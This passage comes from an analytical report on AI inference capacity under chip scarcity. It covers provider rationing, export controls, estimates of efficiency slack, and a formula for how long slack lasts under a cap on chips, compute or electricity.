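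Musk disputes that Anthropic needs less capacity. According to 凤凰网, he says Anthropic will very likely keep renting from SpaceX and wants much more capacity, and that Google has also asked for more. Musk has an interest in saying so, since Anthropic provided nearly a third of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue.

Some users reported getting less even as rents fell. In December, brokers told The Information that some AI startups were quietly trying to get rid of rented capacity (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*). The same month, subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan complained that their quotas had dropped after the December 1 reset (TechRadar, *‘It is unacceptable’*). A provider may limit a flat-rate plan because heavy users cost too much, so a tighter quota doesn't prove that chips are scarce.

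### Chinese developers under export controls

The export controls have changed which chips Chinese companies use, and therefore which efficiency methods help them most. Nvidia made the H800 for China with slower links between chips than the H100 has. The later H20 can do far less arithmetic relative to its memory bandwidth. By Erdil's formula, a model that uses all its 8-bit weights for every token should run in batches of about 300 requests on an H100 but fewer than 40 on an H20. Enlarging batches or using speculative decoding therefore stops helping at a much smaller batch size on an H20. Methods that avoid arithmetic, such as reusing the KV cache, help more.

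Moonshot AI combined efficiency gains with rationing. The 2024 paper on its serving system, Mooncake, reports a gain in capacity and describes a policy for periods of overload. The system predicts whether the decode chips will have room for a reply and, if not, rejects the request before prefill to avoid wasting work on a reply the chips can't finish.

DeepSeek had to ration even though it was already efficient. In February 2025, shortly after releasing R1, it stopped accepting new API payments for nearly three weeks, citing a shortage of server capacity. Its fleet data from the end of that month show that it was already using the main batching and scheduling methods. Three weeks is too short to design a new model, so DeepSeek must have found more capacity, tuned its software or waited for demand to fall. Improvements such as the new drafter for V4 came later.

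Alibaba also remained short of capacity after a large efficiency gain. By October 2025, it was sharing chips among rarely used models. The following month, according to Alderson, Alibaba Cloud's CEO said the company couldn't deploy new servers as fast as demand was growing. In March 2026, Alderson found that Alibaba Cloud was serving one of its main models on OpenRouter at a median of 6 tokens per second, about a sixth of Epoch AI's minimum. The sharing system could hardly have prevented this, because it adds little capacity for popular models.

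Export controls may not explain that slow service. Alderson points out that Alibaba Cloud's international business is based in Singapore and serves customers worldwide, so the restrictions may apply to it differently. American providers were short of chips that month too.

Chinese developers would probably have done much of their efficiency work without the controls. OpenAI and Google faced no such limits and also developed efficient methods, such as 4-bit models and speculative decoding. DeepSeek's compressed KV cache, which Kimi K2.6 also uses, would save money on any chip, so a company trying to undercut its rivals has reason to develop it even when chips are plentiful. The controls may have made such work more urgent, but the size of that effect is unknown because there is no comparable Chinese developer with unrestricted access to chips.

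The controls more clearly changed where companies bought and what they bought. Chinese companies rented advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centers, and in November 2026 the US introduced a rule to block this remote access. SemiAnalysis expects some of those chips to go to American customers instead, according to Parekh. That would ease the American shortage without adding to the world's capacity.

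### Whether scarcity made providers more efficient

The order of events differs among the four companies with the clearest record:

| Provider | Efficiency work | Rationing | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Began years earlier | March 2026 | New chips, and higher limits in May |
| Moonshot | At the same time | By 2024 | More requests served, but still some rejected |
| DeepSeek | Largely in place already | February 2025 | Payments resumed within three weeks |
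| Alibaba | In use by October 2025 | Slow replies in March 2026 | Demand had already outrun new servers |

None of these cases shows efficiency ending a shortage by itself. If Anthropic's usage grew eight times as much as planned, recovering idle time, which might yield 1.2 to 1.5×, would have covered only a small part of the gap. Alderson expected TurboQuant, a new method of compressing the KV cache, to relieve the shortage only briefly.

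A company can impose a quota in a day, while a new serving system takes months and a new model design even longer. Providers can therefore ration first even when large efficiency gains are possible, so early rationing is weak evidence that few such gains remained.

The evidence is better that scarcity changes which efficiency gains are worth pursuing. Moonshot's early rejection of requests has little value on a half-empty fleet, and Alibaba's chip sharing is worth more when each freed H20 is hard to replace. Anthropic didn't have to go as far because it could rent 220,000 more GPUs. If no chips had been available, it might have kept its peak-hour limits, moved more users to smaller models or taken chips from research. Engineers would also have had more reason to pursue gains that now cost more than buying capacity.

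## How long the slack would last under a cap

Anthropic ended its peak-hour limits in 2026 by renting more chips. Under a cap, a provider would have only its slack and later efficiency gains to meet growing demand. How long those would be enough depends on the size of the slack and how much faster demand grows than efficiency.

### The slack in three fleets

The table multiplies the gains from earlier sections for three kinds of fleet. The factors, in order, are use of idle time, better serving software, fewer bits and smaller models. A factor of 1 means that the operator already has the gain or can't choose it, or that another factor already includes it. The last column is the geometric mean of the low and high ends of the range, since few fleets would be at the same end on every factor.

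| Fleet | Low end | High end | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-run frontier provider | 1.2 × 1.1 × 1 × 1 = 1.3 | 1.5 × 1.4 × 1 × 1.3 = 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Ordinary cloud operator | 1.2 × 1.1 × 1 × 1 = 1.3 | 2 × 2.3 × 1.9 × 1 = 8.7 | 3.4 |
| Mostly idle company fleet | 3.6 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 3.6 | 9.8 × 1 × 1.9 × 1 = 19 | 8.2 |

For the frontier provider, the software factor ranges from 1.09× (Lambda's gain on B200s) to 1.4× (the estimate for a fleet of mostly new chips). The factor may already include some quantization. Smaller models add a further 1.3× if users who insist on the best model take up 70% of chip time.

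The cloud operator could double its output if its average load is half its peak. The range of 1.1 to 2.3 comes from tests of routing, caching and separate prefill chips against modern baselines. The gain of 1.9 from using fewer bits applies only if the operator still serves 16-bit models. The operator gains nothing from smaller models because its customers choose which models to run.

For the company fleet, the low figure comes from Alibaba's rise in utilization from 13.3% on its least busy chips to 48.1%. The high figure comes from the gap between Cast AI's average of 5% and its example of a well-used cluster at 49%. Packing several models onto shared chips also fills batches, so a separate factor for serving software could count that gain twice.

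The table leaves out continuous batching and paged memory, which the main serving programs already include, and speculative decoding, which adds little once batches are full. It also leaves out moving chips from research to serving customers.

Some operators have more slack than the table shows because their software is immature. AMD's MI355X served the model Qwen3.5 at 192 tokens per second per chip in February and 3,660 in May, according to Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026). Three changes to an open-source serving program produced this 19-fold gain, which was so large mostly because the starting point was poor.

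The large slack in idle fleets adds little to the total. Suppose 80 chips in well-run fleets each serve 1 unit of work and could serve 2, while 20 chips in idle fleets each serve 0.1 and could serve 1. The idle fleets have a slack of 10, but they serve only 2 of the 82 units served now. Together the fleets could serve 180 units, so the total slack is 2.2, compared with 2 for the well-run fleets alone.

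Token counts provide a rough check on the table. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that all providers together process about 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or 5 billion per second, probably including input tokens. By Epoch AI's fitted formulas, the GB200 and GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025 could process about 180 billion tokens per second with 8,000-token inputs, 36 times as many. But the best published runs reached only about a quarter of the fitted throughput, and developers such as OpenAI use about half their compute for research and training. Dividing by 4 and then by 2 to account for these reduces the ratio to 4.5. The same calculation with 128,000-token inputs gives 1.6. Both ratios are close to the table's middle values for the first two fleets. Including older chips would raise them, and including closed models larger than Kimi K2.6 would lower them.

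### How fast demand and capacity grow

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the number of tokens processed was growing about tenfold a year, both at Google and across all providers. The arithmetic capacity of the world's chips was growing 3.4-fold a year and their memory bandwidth 4.1-fold. Inference capacity should eventually grow at the slower of these two rates. In Epoch AI's model, the capacity to serve a fixed AI model at a fixed request length grew 3.4-fold a year for both short and long inputs.

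Hardware growth may slow even without a cap. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Bogaart and colleagues note that the rate was about sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total stock will fall toward the same rate.

Tokens grew tenfold a year while hardware grew 3.4-fold, so tokens per unit of hardware grew about 2.9-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress from prices is almost the same, at 3.2 to 3.3× a year. The match is weak evidence that either figure is right, because they measure different things. A model that solves a task with half as many tokens counts as progress in the price-based estimate but lowers the token count. Moving chips from training to inference, or reducing their idle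 time, raises tokens per unit of hardware without any algorithmic progress.

Cached tokens alone can also produce such a figure. Suppose a fleet processes 100 billion uncached input tokens a day, and a year later it processes the same 100 billion plus 190 billion cached ones. Its token count has risen 2.9-fold, but if a cached token takes an eighth as much work as an uncached one, as OpenRouter's prices suggest, the work has grown by only 24%.

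Both figures are also too uncertain for the match to mean much. The quotient would still fall inside Gundlach and colleagues' interval for GPQA Diamond (1.54 to 6.75×) if tokens had grown sixfold or twentyfold.

### The time until the slack is gone

Call the slack *S*, and suppose that each year demand grows by a factor *d* and efficiency by a factor *g*. If demand is 1 when the cap begins, it is *d*^*t* after *t* years, and the fleet can serve *S* × *g*^*t*. The slack is gone when the two are equal:

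*S* × *g*^*t* = *d*^*t*

Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for *t* gives:

*t* = ln *S* ÷ (ln *d* − ln *g*)

With a slack of 3, tenfold growth in demand and threefold growth in efficiency, this is 1.10 ÷ (2.30 − 1.10), or 0.91 years.

| Slack (*S*) | Demand growth (*d*) | Efficiency growth (*g*) | Time until the slack is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10× | 3× | 7 months |
| 3 | 10× | 3× | 11 months |
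| 3 | 10× | 1× (none) | 6 months |
| 10 | 10× | 3× | 23 months |
| 10 | 10× | 1× (none) | 12 months |
| 3 | 2.5× | 3× | Never |

The time depends on the logarithm of the slack, so a fleet with a slack of 10 lasts only about twice as long as one with a slack of 3. An engineering project that raises throughput by 20% adds less than two months and may take longer than that to finish.

Uncertainty about *g* matters more. Across Gundlach and colleagues' interval for *g*, a slack of 3 would last 7 to 34 months if demand grew tenfold a year.

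It is easy to count the same method in both *S* and *g*. Suppose a slack of 3 includes 1.5× from switching to 4-bit arithmetic, a form of quantization. The historical threefold rate also includes gains from quantization. If the switch accounts for 1.5× of the first year's threefold gain, only 2× is new, and the slack lasts 8 months instead of 11. To avoid double counting, *S* should include only methods that operators could already use when the cap began, and *g* only later improvements.

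The formula also assumes constant growth, but tenfold annual growth can't last long. After three years, 5 billion tokens per second would become 5 trillion, or about 600 per second for every person on Earth. If demand instead grows 10-fold in the first year, 5-fold in the second and 2.5-fold in the third, while efficiency keeps tripling each year, a fleet with a slack of 3 still runs out after 11 months. But a fleet with a slack of more than 5.6 gets through the first two years, and after that efficiency grows faster than demand, so the fleet can avoid a shortage altogether.

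### Prices and the rebound effect

The formula requires demand growth at a fixed price. The tenfold figure doesn't measure that, because many prices fell while use grew. For example, Epoch AI notes that GPT-4o cost four to six times less than GPT-4 at launch.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is a constant *e*, a threefold price cut multiplies use by 3^*e*. The table assumes that prices fell threefold and use grew tenfold each year, that efficiency gains caused the entire price fall, and that efficiency would keep tripling each year under the cap.

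| Elasticity | Demand growth at a fixed price | A slack of 3 lasts, if prices keep falling | A slack of 3 lasts, if prices stay fixed | Yearly price rise needed once the slack is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10× | 11 months | 11 months | No price is high enough |
| 0.5 | 5.8× | 11 months | 20 months | 3.7× |
| 1 | 3.3× | 11 months | 10 years | 1.1× |

Providers could therefore make the slack last much longer by keeping prices fixed as their costs fell. Competition would push them to cut prices instead, at least while they had spare chips.

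The elasticity is hard to estimate because models became more capable as they got cheaper, and better models attract new uses at any price. It is also unclear how much prices fell. In Zhu's data, the average posted price of a token rose slightly. If customers respond to that price, the tenfold growth happened at a roughly constant price, and the first row of the table is the closest match.

Economists call it a rebound effect when cheaper service leads to new use that cancels part of the saving. With an elasticity of 1, the new use cancels all of it. If efficiency triples and prices fall to a third, use also triples, and the slack runs out at the same time as it would have with no efficiency gains and fixed prices. With a higher elasticity, passing on efficiency gains through lower prices makes the shortage come sooner.

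The best evidence of rebound in AI comes from training. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2025) estimates the energy used to train models over about a decade. This energy use grew exponentially even though chips and algorithms became more efficient, because developers trained larger models. This is a correlation, and developers might have trained larger models without the efficiency gains. Rebound doesn't always cancel the savings. The paper cites earlier work showing that the energy use of data centers rose only about 5% between 2012 and 2018 while demand for computation grew exponentially.

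### More work per user

Agents can increase demand even if the number of users stays the same. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) cites OpenRouter data showing that agents use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. If a tenth of chat requests became agent tasks, total tokens would rise 2.4-fold (0.9 + 0.1 × 15). The computing work would rise by less, because most of an agent's input is already in the cache.

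Under a cap on chips, operators could still buy ordinary memory and solid-state drives to hold more of that cache, but the extra storage would help only until the chips' arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth became the limit.

AI companies' employees also compete with customers for chips. Coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at public prices, has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, it would grow 4,000-fold in a year, so it must slow down soon. But if companies gave this use priority, the capacity left for customers could shrink even with the same total number of chips.

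### Whether efficiency would keep improving

Moving chips from research to customers would delay the shortage, but slower research would reduce later efficiency gains and offset part of the delay. Suppose a developer with a slack of 2 uses a third of its compute to serve customers and the rest for research. Moving half of its research compute to inference doubles what it can serve, equivalent to raising its slack to 4. If efficiency still tripled every year, the slack would last 14 months instead of 7. If research slows by half, efficiency grows only 1.7-fold a year and the slack lasts 9 to 10 months, so more than half of the extra 7 months is lost.

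AI systems could speed up research instead. Tadepalli models AI research with a fixed amount of compute and estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort yields 1.07 doublings of efficiency, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Efficiency gains can accelerate without new chips if this figure is above 1 and AI takes over research tasks quickly enough, but they slow down if it is below 1. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations, so a constant *g* is mainly a convenient assumption.

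Tadepalli's model includes the compute that runs automated researchers but leaves out possible shortages of compute for training and experiments. Those shortages are likely under a cap, especially if developers move chips to serving customers, so the cap may slow efficiency gains more than the model implies.

AI-written serving software is already increasing the output of existing chips, but the possible gains are limited. With 64 to 256 agent sessions running, doubleAI's software for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came within about 10% of a B200's maximum output, given the chip's arithmetic speed, its memory bandwidth and the time agents spend waiting for tools. Even perfect software could multiply output on that model and chip by only about another 1.1. If AI tools brought every operator close to the limit within a year, *g* would be high that year and then drop, unless new models needed less work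 per task.

### What the cap counts

The formula has no term for hardware growth, which is correct only if operators can't replace their chips. A cap on the number of chips, on total computing power or on electricity would let them swap old chips for better ones.

Arithmetic speed is a poor measure of how much this would help. Li's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* uses the *Inference Performance Index* (Li, 2026), which also counts memory and the links between chips. The paper found that capacity for agents' requests grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, a gain of about 1.8× per unit of computing power.

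Suppose an operator has 3,600 H100s and retires 720 of them. In the table, a GB300 has 25 times the agent capacity of an H100 and 2.5 times its 8-bit speed, based on the index's figures.

| What the cap limits | New chips allowed | Capacity for agents, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| All new chips (no replacement) | None, so it keeps the 720 H100s | 1× |
| Total 8-bit computing power | 288 GB300s (4 racks) | 2.8× |
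| Number of chips | 720 GB300s (10 racks) | 5.8× |

If a cap limits the number of chips, replacing a fifth of them would add more capacity than the middle estimate of slack for a cloud operator. Combined with threefold efficiency gains, the replacement would increase the fleet's capacity 17-fold that year, more than enough to meet a tenfold rise in demand. A fleet already made up of GB300s would gain far less until its operator could buy the next generation.

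The slack would also last longer under a cap on computing power. If the gain per unit of computing power stayed at 1.8× a year, a slack of 3 would last 21 months instead of 11. But that gain came in a year when new chips made up about 60% of the stock, so operators could repeat it only by replacing chips at a similar pace.

Changing how chips are connected can also raise output under a cap on the number of chips. Wing VC cites SemiAnalysis measurements in which a B200 served DeepSeek-R1 at 941 tokens per second in an eight-chip server and 4,130 in a 72-chip rack, 4.4 times as many per chip.

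A cap on electricity might allow the most growth. Koparkar reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks delivered up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of GB300 racks on agent tasks. This is a vendor's best case, and the GB300 setup it was measured against may have been far from optimal. Even a small fraction of that gain would still delay the shortage considerably. Artificial Analysis measures how many agents a system can serve per megawatt, which would be more useful under such a cap than tokens per chip.

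A complete halt to production would be stricter than any of these caps. Operators couldn't replace chips that failed, so the stock would shrink.

### Who would run short first

The formula gives one date for the whole fleet, but some users would face shortages earlier. Frontier providers have the least slack, so people who want the best models would probably notice first. If demand grew at the same rate for both, a frontier provider with a slack of 2 would run short after about 7 months, and a company with a slack of 10 after almost two years. The second company could rent out its idle chips, but smaller models would be the easiest to run on scattered machines.

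Demand also varies during the day. If demand at the busiest hour is 1.5 times the average, a provider with a slack of 2 reaches its limit at that hour once average demand has grown by a third, which takes about 3 months at the rates above. Users would first see slower replies or tighter quotas at busy times, as Anthropic's customers did in 2026, and later an all-day shortage.

Slowing replies would gain about 1.2× on standard services, which would add less than two months. Moving users to smaller models could add more. If users who insist on the best model take up only 20% of chip time, the 2.8× gain would last about 10 months. If they take up 70%, the move would add less than 3 months, and the frontier provider's high estimate already includes that gain.

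Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of tokens from large models. Providers would then reserve those models for the most valuable work, such as coding, and everyday users would switch to smaller ones. Heavy users of flat-rate plans would be among the first affected, as they were in 2026. Companies that rent chips on short contracts would face rising rents sooner than companies with multi-year contracts or their own chips.

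Everyday users might still get better answers. Epoch AI notes that small models have been catching up quickly with earlier frontier models, so a user who moves to a smaller model may soon get answers as good as those from last year's best model. Under a cap, this would depend on developers keeping enough chips to research and train those smaller models.
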